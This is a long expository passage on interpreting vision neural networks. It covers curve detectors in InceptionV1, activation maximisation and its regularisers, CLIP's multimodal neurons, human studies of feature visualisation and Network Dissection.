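To test whether the units form a family, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that activated one unit, rotated them, and recorded the responses of every unit in the family. Each unit had a bell-shaped tuning curve around its preferred angle, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose. This shows that the units respond to rotated versions of the same feature. This alone doesn't show that the feature is a curve, because everything else in a photograph, such as the spokes of a wheel, rotates with it.

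Drawn curves remove this ambiguity. Cammarata and colleagues varied the radius and angle of simple curves in small steps and plotted the activation for each combination. The best drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and they resembled the unit's synthesised image in angle and curvature. A curve alone, without a clock or a wheel, is therefore enough to activate the unit strongly. However, this figure is relative to the average photograph, so it does not show whether a drawing activates the unit more than the best photographs do. Pospisil and colleagues made that comparison for their V4-like units in AlexNet, and photographs nearly always produced the stronger activation.

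The best evidence that the unit detects curves in general is that it responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and that changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The unit also tolerated a wider range of angles when the curve was tighter. This is expected, since a tight curve changes direction more over a given length, and a full circle contains every direction.

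The same plots showed that, along the edges of the region of strong response, changes in angle or radius too small for a person to notice moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and found the same problem among edge detectors in the network's second layer. They varied only two properties of a drawing, so changes to individual pixels could probably disrupt the units much more. The units respond to many kinds of curve, but not equally to all curves that look alike.

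Straight edges at suitable angles also produced a partial response, so the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, each made of two straight lines that met at a corner, and varied their size and rotation. The unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve at some point, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle most resembled the curve. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the maximum response rose at every stage. A curve is thus the best stimulus in this series, but the unit also responds to lines and angles that resemble part of a curve.

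### Reading a curve detector from its weights

All these tests measure only how the unit responds to images, but an experimenter can also read a network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) uses them to explain how the units produce their responses. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to short edges at one angle. Later units combine these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and small, early curve detectors. The units in 3b combine the lines and early curves into full curves.

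The same spatial arrangement recurs from stage to stage. A 3b curve detector has a five-by-five grid of weights for each early curve detector, one weight for each relative position. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show the grid for an early detector with the same preferred angle. The large positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the preferred curve, and the weights around them are near zero or slightly negative. At each point along the arc, the unit adds evidence for a small curve that runs along the tangent. For an early detector with the opposite preferred angle, the weights along the arc are negative.

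In a simplified example, the arc passes through five positions. Each position has a weight of +1 for an early detector A with the same preferred angle and −1 for an early detector B with the opposite preferred angle. The constant b is −3.

| Image | Sum before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Complete curve: A gives 1 at all five positions | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Fragment: A gives 1 at two positions | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
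| Curve turned by 180°: B gives 1 at all five positions | −5 − 3 = −8 | 0 |
| Texture: A and B both give 1 at all five positions | 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

The unit responds to the complete curve but not to a fragment, an inverted curve or a texture with curves running both ways. The inverted curve gives the lowest sum, as curves at the wrong angle gave the lowest values for 3b:379. Connections from line detectors would also explain the results for the drawn angles, since a straight line that follows the tangent at one point activates part of the pattern.

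When Cammarata and colleagues tested the earlier curve detectors with drawn curves, those units responded to one range of angles and, more weakly, to the range on the opposite side. The 3b units had no such secondary response, and the inhibition may also explain this difference. In the example, if A also gave 0.3 for an inverted curve, the sum would be 1.5 − 5 − 3 = −6.5, so the output would still be zero.

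Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared the weights of four 3b curve detectors whose preferred angles were 90° apart. Each had positive weights from the early detector with its own preferred angle and negative weights from the opposite one. From one detector to the next, the arc of weights turned by 90° as well. This property is called equivariance. If g stands for a rotation and f(x) for the list of the curve detectors' activations for image x, then

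f(g · x) = g · f(x).

On the left, g rotates the image. On the right, it moves each activation to the unit whose preferred angle is further round by the same amount. With ten evenly spaced units, turning the image by 36° would move every activation one place along the list. The relation is only approximate for InceptionV1, because its units are not evenly spaced and one may have connections that the others lack. Olah and colleagues chose those four units because their weights were unusually clean and their spacing regular, so they show the pattern most clearly.

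The outgoing weights of curve detectors provide evidence about what the units are for. Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a receptive field alone cannot provide this. Units in the next layer combine curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and solid curved surfaces. In a circle detector, the positive weights for each curve detector lie on the side of the circle where its curve belongs. In another group of units, the curves face away from the centre. The same patterns occur at several scales, with early layers combining small curves into small circles and later layers combining larger curves into larger circles. These weights show that later units combine the signals in a way that suits curves, but they don't show how much accuracy the network would lose without the curve detectors.

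### Which connections to leave out

A diagram of this kind omits most of the connections. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of the long tail of smaller weights, although they saw no sign of a second cause of activation among them. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies the choice of which connections to show, and how much the unit's responses would change if the network had only those connections.

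They answered this by deleting connections. For each grid of weights between two filters, they used gradients, which measure how the chosen unit's activation responds to small changes, to estimate how much the activation depended on that grid. They kept the highest-scoring grids, set the rest to zero without retraining, and compared the unit's activations before and after for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For one unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, keeping 13 of 12,864 grids was enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. Other units' activations changed after far fewer grids were removed, so a small diagram is accurate for some units and misleading for others. Choosing grids by the size of their weights worked less well than using gradients, so explaining a unit by its largest weights alone may be misleading.

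Hamblin and colleagues also tested the idea that circle detectors consist of curve detectors. They presented quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and rotations to an AlexNet unit that responds to concentric circles (Conv4:53), then kept only the connections most important for its response to one arc. The reduced network still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. When they made a second reduced network for an arc at another angle, the two networks shared less than a tenth of their combined connections. The unit thus seems to handle each part of a circle through largely separate connections, as the account of InceptionV1 predicts. Right-angled corners suppressed the unit, again through connections that differed with the corner's rotation. Because the test used a circle detector in another network, it supports the general account rather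 than the exact wiring of 3b:379.

### Building the units by hand

If the explanation of the InceptionV1 units is right, it should be possible to set suitable weights by hand, without training. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits*. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. According to Shah's summary, the person who set the weights did not look at the original network's weights while doing so, and the hand-made network has about 50,000 parameters. Most units are rotated copies of others, so setting the parameters took far fewer than 50,000 separate decisions. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50, which would leave roughly 1,000 decisions.

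*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-made and original units by their responses to drawn curves. The hand-made units approximate the originals across a range of radii and angles but, as Shah points out, are less robust to colour and texture. The explanation therefore covers shape tuning better than generality. Something in the network beyond this arrangement of lines and tangents must allow the original units to respond to a curve whatever its colours.

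The comparison shows that the proposed algorithm can produce similar tuning, but it does not prove that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because different weights can produce similar responses to the same drawings. The strongest case combines the hand-made units with the original weights, which have the predicted arrangement. Even together, these do not show that later layers would work as well with the hand-made units. A stricter test would replace the original units with the hand-made ones inside InceptionV1, leave every other weight alone, and measure accuracy on photographs. Weaknesses with colour and texture would matter much more in that test than with drawn curves.

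Editing the network can test other explanations based on weights. Olah reports that removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The effect was specific to the cases the explanation predicted, which is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

### Gaps, cups and the cost of the method

The ten curve detectors cover the full circle of angles only together with less selective units. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the units' responses to drawn curves on a radial tuning curve, a circular diagram in which distance from the centre represents activation. Each unit forms a petal pointing towards its preferred angle, and the petals leave two large gaps near the top of the diagram and smaller ones near the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues explain the gaps partly by other units in the layer, called double curve detectors,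 which respond to curves at two different angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features, found with a sparse autoencoder, that fill several of the gaps.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Cammarata, revises the account of the curve detector family. Fel and colleagues searched InceptionV1's activations for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that was active for curves at every angle. When they rotated a drawn curve through 360°, the group's combined activity traced a closed loop, which they split into components that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The component that repeats once accounted for 59% of the variance and distinguishes a curve from its inverted version. The one that repeats twice accounted for 18% and gives the same value for both. The one that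 repeats three times accounted for 12%. Because enough such components can describe any closed loop, they compared the result with a random baseline and found it far from chance.

On this view, the network represents the angle of a curve as one continuous quantity, and each of the ten units responds to a limited range of angles. The earlier measurements of those units are still valid, but the number of units and their exact preferred angles matter less. The gaps are angles to which no single unit responds strongly, though the layer as a whole still represents them.

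Labels are also less certain in the layer above. Unit 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed a simpler explanation, which is that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore describe it as a detector for tilted circles and use it to show that labelling can be subjective. Drawn curves alone would have led to the wrong label, as drawings did for Pospisil and colleagues' Conv2-113 until it was tested with photographs. It is not safe to use either kind of stimulus in place of the other.

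The method is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They argue that this much effort is not always necessary, because they had understood the basics at first glance and because a synthesised image and a few photographs usually reveal a group's main function. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. The team cannot have studied most of those units nearly as closely as 3b:379, so the evidence for the ten curve detectors does not extend to the rest of the 3,000.

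### Curve detectors in other networks

*Zoom In* reports curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network that Olah and colleagues had examined carefully. They show examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, and report that a couple of low-level features also form in networks trained on Places photographs instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence "anecdotal". It shows that the units resemble each other, but they did not repeat the full set of tests on each network or compare the weights, so they have not shown that the networks compute curves in the same way.

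Some support also comes from an odd feature of the synthesised images for curve detectors, which contain short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues found this "combing" in many networks, including ones trained on Places, and mention a macaque V4 neuron whose synthesised best stimulus was a circular shape with lines pointing outwards. Combing might help the units respond to fur or to objects such as spoked wheels and clock faces, or it might be a by-product of how earlier units detect edges. Nobody has established the cause, so its recurrence could reflect a shared way of computing curves or similar photographs.

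Olah and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The network's accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but the layer corresponding to 3b contained curve detectors and several other groups known from InceptionV1. Training again produced a curve detector as one of the patterns to be copied, which is informative because the architecture imposed only the rotated copies, and with them the coverage of all angles. They regard the reappearance of curve detectors as a successful prediction.

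*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the finding to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of passing it through a stack of convolutional layers. It reports curve-detecting features and tests them with drawn curves of various angles and curvatures. For each angle, it plots a feature's highest activation over all patches and curvatures. This can reveal a preferred angle but not how the response depends on curvature, which was central to the tests of 3b:379. The features are also extracted from the network and need not correspond to single units, so the results are better evidence that networks learn to represent curves at particular angles than that they generally devote individual units to the task.

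## The images that excite a unit most

Cammarata and colleagues began their study of curve detectors with images that activate a unit strongly, as most research on hidden units does. To get such images, an experimenter can either run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, or have a program synthesise an image from scratch. Neither method requires a guess about what the unit detects, whereas drawing shapes to test it does.

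### The top photographs

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that an experimenter who ranks photographs must decide how many to keep and then work out what they have in common. Often only part of a photograph caused the response, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) isolated the part of a picture that excites a unit. They trained a network much like AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. For a random selection of feature maps, they took the nine strongest activations over a separate set of pictures and traced each one back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then reversed the network's operations one layer at a time. To undo max pooling, they recorded the position of each largest value during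 the forward pass and put the value back there during the reversal. They then applied a ReLU and a flipped copy of the layer's filters. The result resembles a small piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

In the second layer, these pictures showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. In the third, they showed textures, such as mesh, and printed text. The fourth layer had dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. For one map in the fifth layer, the nine photograph patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the traced pictures all showed the grass in the background. Someone who looked only at the foreground objects would have found no label for this map.

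Zeiler and Fergus checked the method by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the activity of its strongest fifth-layer map. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure in the traced picture. They also recorded the network's output, which did not always depend on the same part of the image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. The most active unit in a layer may therefore have little to do with the network's answer. They illustrated the test with only three photographs and did not count how many maps had a clear subject, so their labels show what kinds of unit exist but not how common they are.

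Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Those for the first two layers showed gaps in the range of detail that the filters covered, and artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. They switched to smaller filters and a step of two pixels, and accuracy improved.

Whole photographs are least helpful for features that occupy very little of an image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that many early features in vision transformers are active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it ranks patches instead of images.

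### Climbing towards a maximum

However carefully an experimenter ranks photographs, they contain whatever usually accompanies a feature, as clocks accompanied curves. Activation maximisation avoids this by treating the image itself as the thing to adjust. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of these methods, credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the problem under that name. If h(x) is a unit's activation for image x, they looked for

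x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, a program could raise the activation of many units simply by multiplying every pixel value by a larger number.

The search starts from random pixels and repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∂h/∂x,

after which it rescales x to length ρ. The gradient ∂h/∂x gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in training.

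Suppose a unit computes h = 3x₁ + 4x₂ from a two-pixel image, with ρ = 10 and η = 1. The gradient is always (3, 4). Starting from (10, 0), where h is 30, the first step gives (13, 4), which rescales to about (9.6, 2.9) and raises h to 40. The second step raises it to 46. The search approaches (6, 8), which is twice the unit's weights and gives an h of 50. For a unit in the first layer, the method therefore recovers the filter. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at different peaks depending on where it starts.

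Erhan and colleagues tested how much the search's starting point affected the resulting pattern. Their networks were not convolutional and had learned without labels, some from 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits and others from 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 pixels square. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit, and most runs ended with much the same pattern, even in the third layer. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits, and some from the networks trained on natural images looked like corners. They also tested each unit on the patterns synthesised for the others, and found that a pattern mostly activated the unit it was made for.

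This second test is a useful check on selectivity, but it compares units only on synthetic patterns, so a unit could pass it and still respond to many unrelated things in real images. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different runs of the search also no longer converged on a single pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the first results had depended on simple data.

The basic step has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same equation and applies it to either one value or a whole feature map.

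### Noise, regularisers and image generators

On networks for ordinary photographs, the basic step usually produces an image of fine, meaningless noise that still activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes such images as a kind of optical illusion for the network and relates them to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them.

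The noise arises partly because the program can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel-square colour image independently. Many tiny changes that each raise the unit's activation can add up to a large activation without forming anything a person would recognise. The network's architecture also contributes. When a filter moves several pixels at a time, or a pooling step shrinks a map, some pixels receive a larger gradient than their neighbours, and a checkerboard pattern builds up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that they do not fully understand the noise.

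The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term or operation that favours more natural images. In its simplest form, the program maximises h(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty and λ sets its weight. R can be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 then has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. This discourages rapid alternation more than a single edge, but it still penalises the edge, so it can hide a unit's real preference for sharp detail. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect.

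A second approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that noise that excites the unit only at one exact position no longer helps. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers to get more recognisable pictures. It also came with a program that displayed a network's activations live as a person moved in front of a webcam.

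The third approach uses a second network, an image generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The program searches over z instead of pixels:

z* = arg max h(G(z)), with x* = G(z*).

Gale and colleagues used a generator of this kind, with 4,096 numbers in z, to make 100 images for each AlexNet unit they studied, but people rarely agreed that a hidden unit's images showed an object. Images from generators look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator. If every picture of a wheel that G can make includes a car, the image for a wheel unit will include a car, just as the top photographs would. Stronger regularisation therefore brings back the problem synthesis was meant to solve.

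### Faces and cats without labels

The best-known early units of this kind come from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They tested whether a network could learn a face detector without being told which images contain faces. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from its internal activations, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Each unit had a limited receptive field, but unlike in a convolutional network, units at different positions did not share weights.

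Of the 37,000 test images, 13,026 were faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For every unit, Le and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counting an image as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold. They reported the accuracy of the best unit at its best threshold, which was 81.7%.

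That figure needs a baseline, because answering "no face" every time would be right for 64.8% of the images. The best unit was right about 6,250 more times than that. Le and colleagues also ran several controls under the same rules:

| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
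| Best unit after training on images without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues chose the unit and threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. But the untrained network had the same advantage and gained only about two points from it. The template control weakens the result more. Comparing each test image directly with a single patch of video achieved more than half of the unit's improvement over giving every image the same answer, so part of the task was easy.

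The faces and the other pictures also came from different collections, so a unit could have responded to some other difference between them, such as how the photographers framed their subjects. This is less likely to be the full explanation because, when Le and colleagues used a standard face detector to remove training images with faces, the best unit did no better than a template. The full network's advantage therefore depended on training images with faces.

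The 48 test images that activated the face unit most were faces, and an image synthesised for it looked like one. The unit still responded when Le and colleagues moved, enlarged or turned the heads in a small set of pictures. They used the same procedure to find a unit for cats' faces, with an accuracy of 74.6% or 74.8% (the paper gives both), and one for human bodies, with 76.7%. The baseline was again 64.8%. All three units carry information about their subjects but make far too many errors to be detectors in a strict sense. The synthesised face contains no information about the images the face unit gets wrong.

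### A photograph, a drawing and a name

The units described so far respond to things that look alike. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units that respond most strongly to images that share a subject but not an appearance. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one part that processes text and another that processes images. They examined the image part, which in their main model is an enlarged ResNet-50.

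One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, to spiders, and to images of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They contrast both with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but barely to drawn faces or text. CLIP's training probably explains why its unit responds to such varied images, since captions may use the same name for a photograph, a cartoon or a poster.

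To estimate how common interpretable units were, the researchers examined a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. For each unit, they looked at synthesised images, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. They judged 76% of the units interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but partly interpretable, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgements, and they counted a unit as interpretable even if it responded to a loose group of associated things. The Spider-Man unit would not count if it had to respond to Spider-Man alone.

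There is some evidence that these units affect CLIP's answers. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When researchers activated it with text, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. This is more than a correlation, but the text presumably activated other units too, so the result cannot be attributed to that unit alone.

CLIP uses several units together to represent most of the people it recognises, rather than a separate unit for each person. The same seems to be true of places. CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit, or even a clear combination of units for related ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction or some more complicated arrangement of activations. We can therefore learn little from a collection of striking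 units about how the network stores most of what it recognises.

### Below the top of the range

The nine photographs out of 50,000 that excite a unit most don't show how it responds to the others. To find out, Goh and colleagues took a unit that responds to Donald Trump and labelled about 650 images from across its range of activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to politicians who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its most negative activations came from images such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

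The wider range of images suggests that the unit responds to something like degree of association with Trump, with Trump himself at the peak, whereas the top photographs alone would have suggested a detector for one person. Only four images gave negative values at first, so the researchers collected ten more for each of two search terms, and these also gave reliably negative values. In other units, Cammarata noticed a distinct change between medium and strong activations. A label based on the images that activate such a unit most strongly does not describe those that activate it moderately.

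A synthesised image has the same limitation, and usually shows only one of the things that can produce a high activation. The diversity term that Cammarata and colleagues used for curve detectors comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. For each synthesised image, the program multiplies the activations of every pair of feature maps in a layer, position by position, and adds up the products for each pair. The resulting table shows which patterns occur together in the image, regardless of where they are. The program then rewards a set of images whose tables differ.

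For one unit in InceptionV1, the single best image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Images made with the diversity term included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to fur instead. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Because the diversity term pushes images to differ, it can also add details that are irrelevant to the unit, including eyes.

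Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, approach the problem through probability. Suppose that p(x) is the probability of an image x in the natural world and s(x) is the activation it produces. Showing only images above a threshold m means sampling from

q(x) ∝ p(x) if s(x) > m, and 0 otherwise.

Strong activations are rare, so most of the images above any threshold lie only just above it, and a small change in m can replace many of them. Zhou and colleagues propose a gradual weighting instead:

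q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where a larger β gives more weight to strong activations. For example, suppose that 900 images have an activation of 0, 90 have 1, nine have 2 and one has 3. A threshold just below 1 keeps 100 images, 90 of which are at the lowest permitted level. With β = 2.3, each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by about ten, so the four levels have total weights of roughly 900, 900, 900 and 1,000. The sample then covers the whole range almost evenly.

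In a test with artificial two-dimensional data, the gradual weighting stayed closer to the original distribution than a threshold with the same average activation, and it changed less when the target moved slightly. Zhou and colleagues then used an image generator to apply the weighting to features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They measure interpretability by how close the images are to the distribution of natural images. This rules out noise, but a realistic image can still mislead a person about what a feature responds to.

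How much the weaker responses matter depends on whether later layers use them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) measured each unit's effect on the output through later attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. For each unit, this effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. This partly justifies focusing on a small set of images, but 2% of a million images is 20,000, far more than the usual nine.

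### Predicting a unit from its images

If images explain a unit, a person who has seen them should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit, either synthesised by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or chosen from the photographs that activated it most. They then said which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. Both kinds of reference image helped participants choose correctly, but photographs helped more than synthesised images.

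Photographs would be expected to do well in this comparison because the reference and test photographs come from the same collection, so they share whatever accompanies the feature as well as the feature itself. If the reference photographs for a curve detector mostly show clocks, a participant who concludes that it detects clocks will often choose correctly. The test photographs also came from opposite ends of the unit's range of responses, which makes the choice easier than predicting a moderate response.

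Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) designed a task that depends more on identifying what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which square's position affected the unit's activation more. Guessing would again be right half the time, but participants who saw no reference images did somewhat better than that, so they are the fair baseline. Participants given synthesised reference images did better than this group, but not substantially better than those given photographs. This is a more serious result for activation maximisation, because its main strength was supposed to be separating causes from features that usually occur with them.

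Geirhos and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that the synthesised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled photographs. This proves that synthesised images can mislead, but not that they do so in unmodified networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined ordinary networks too, and found that these process synthesised images quite differently from photographs. They also proved that the method is reliable only for a very restricted class of functions. Knowing where an arbitrary function peaks does not determine its value anywhere else, so inferring a unit's response to ordinary images from its best image requires a further assumption.

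Synthesised images can still be useful if they serve only to suggest a hypothesis. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used them this way for the fur unit, predicting which photographs should activate it and then looking at those photographs. Cammarata and colleagues went further, testing their hypothesis with drawn curves, rotated photographs and the weights themselves. A hypothesis based on a misleading image would probably have failed one of those tests. This defence does not extend to a catalogue of thousands of units labelled from their best images alone, because those labels have not been tested.

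More capable networks have not made the task easier. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared a range of vision models and found none whose units were easier for people to predict than GoogLeNet's, even though the newer models were larger and trained on more data. The same distinction appears in the title of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which concerns vision foundation models, large networks meant to serve many purposes.

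Experiments with people are too slow to cover every unit in a large network, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A program replaces the participant and uses a measure of visual similarity to compare the test images with the references. A unit scores well if the test image that strongly activates it is the one that looks more like its other top images. The score can rank units by how consistent their top images look, but it doesn't show which shared feature, such as a clock or a curve, makes them consistent.

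## Matching units to labelled objects in scenes

An experimenter can find out which feature a unit's top images share by asking people to name it, or by comparing the unit's activations with photographs in which someone has already outlined and named the objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, began with the first approach. They compared two networks that shared AlexNet's architecture, one trained to recognise ImageNet's object categories and the other trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million Places photographs. The scene network's training labels included "bedroom" but not "bed", so any unit that detected beds had to be a by-product of learning to recognise scenes.

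One experiment gave some reason to expect such units. Zhou and colleagues took pictures that the scene network classified correctly and in which people had outlined the objects. They deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the wall in only 28%, while the bookcase remained in 96% of bookshops. The network therefore relied on certain objects, but it could have detected each one with many units together rather than a single unit.

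### Naming the top 60 images

Zhou and colleagues wanted to show people only the part of each image that affected a unit, so they first measured the unit's receptive field. From 200,000 images, they took those that activated the unit most. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels with random values and moved it across each image three pixels at a time, which took about 5,000 altered copies per image. This gave a map of how much covering each place changed the unit's activation. They centred each map on the unit's most active position and averaged the maps. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, after pooling, the average receptive field was 72 pixels wide, although the network's connections reach across 195 pixels.

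Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the relevant regions of each unit's top 60 images. They described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To show they were paying attention, they had to reject three additional images with strongly negative scores. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues required a precision above 75%, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed.

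Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later asked raters whether the best human descriptions of the scene network's units were valid, and counted the valid ones by type:

| Layer | Units | Valid description of any kind | Valid description as an object | No valid description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 2 (2%) | 39 |
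| Conv2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 22 (9%) | 130 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 109 (28%) | 137 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 127 (33%) | 126 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 114 (45%) | 62 |

The share of object units thus rises steadily with depth. In the 2014 study, however, 141 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (55%) detected objects, compared with 114 here, so the count depends on the rules for accepting a description. The 2014 paper gives the object-trained network's shares only as a graph, but the graph clearly shows fewer units for objects and scenes, and more for simple elements and for parts of objects, which were most common around Conv4. The network's last convolutional layer included 15 units for dogs, which reflects the many animals among ImageNet's categories.

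To explain why the scene network had units for some objects and not others, Zhou and colleagues (2014) used 8,220 fully annotated pictures of the same kinds of scene. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most useful clue. The network therefore seems to develop units for objects that help it tell scenes apart.

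Precision is an easy test to pass, for two reasons. The workers chose the theme after seeing the images, so they could pick a broad word such as "building", which covers more of them than a narrow one. The 60 images are also only the top 0.03% of the collection, so a unit can pass even if it misses most instances of its class, as Gale and colleagues object.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the raters with a dataset called Broden. It combines several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added colour names. Broden has 1,197 concepts, and one pixel can belong to several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit, the method works as follows:

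1. Record the unit's feature map for every image, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the concept masks, filling in the values between the original positions.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's active region.
4. Compare the active region with the mask for each concept, adding up pixels over all images that have labels of that type (objects, colours and so on).
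5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both the active region and the mask / pixels in at least one of them.

It is 1 if the two coincide exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues report that the choice of 0.04 affects how many units get a label but not how networks rank against each other.

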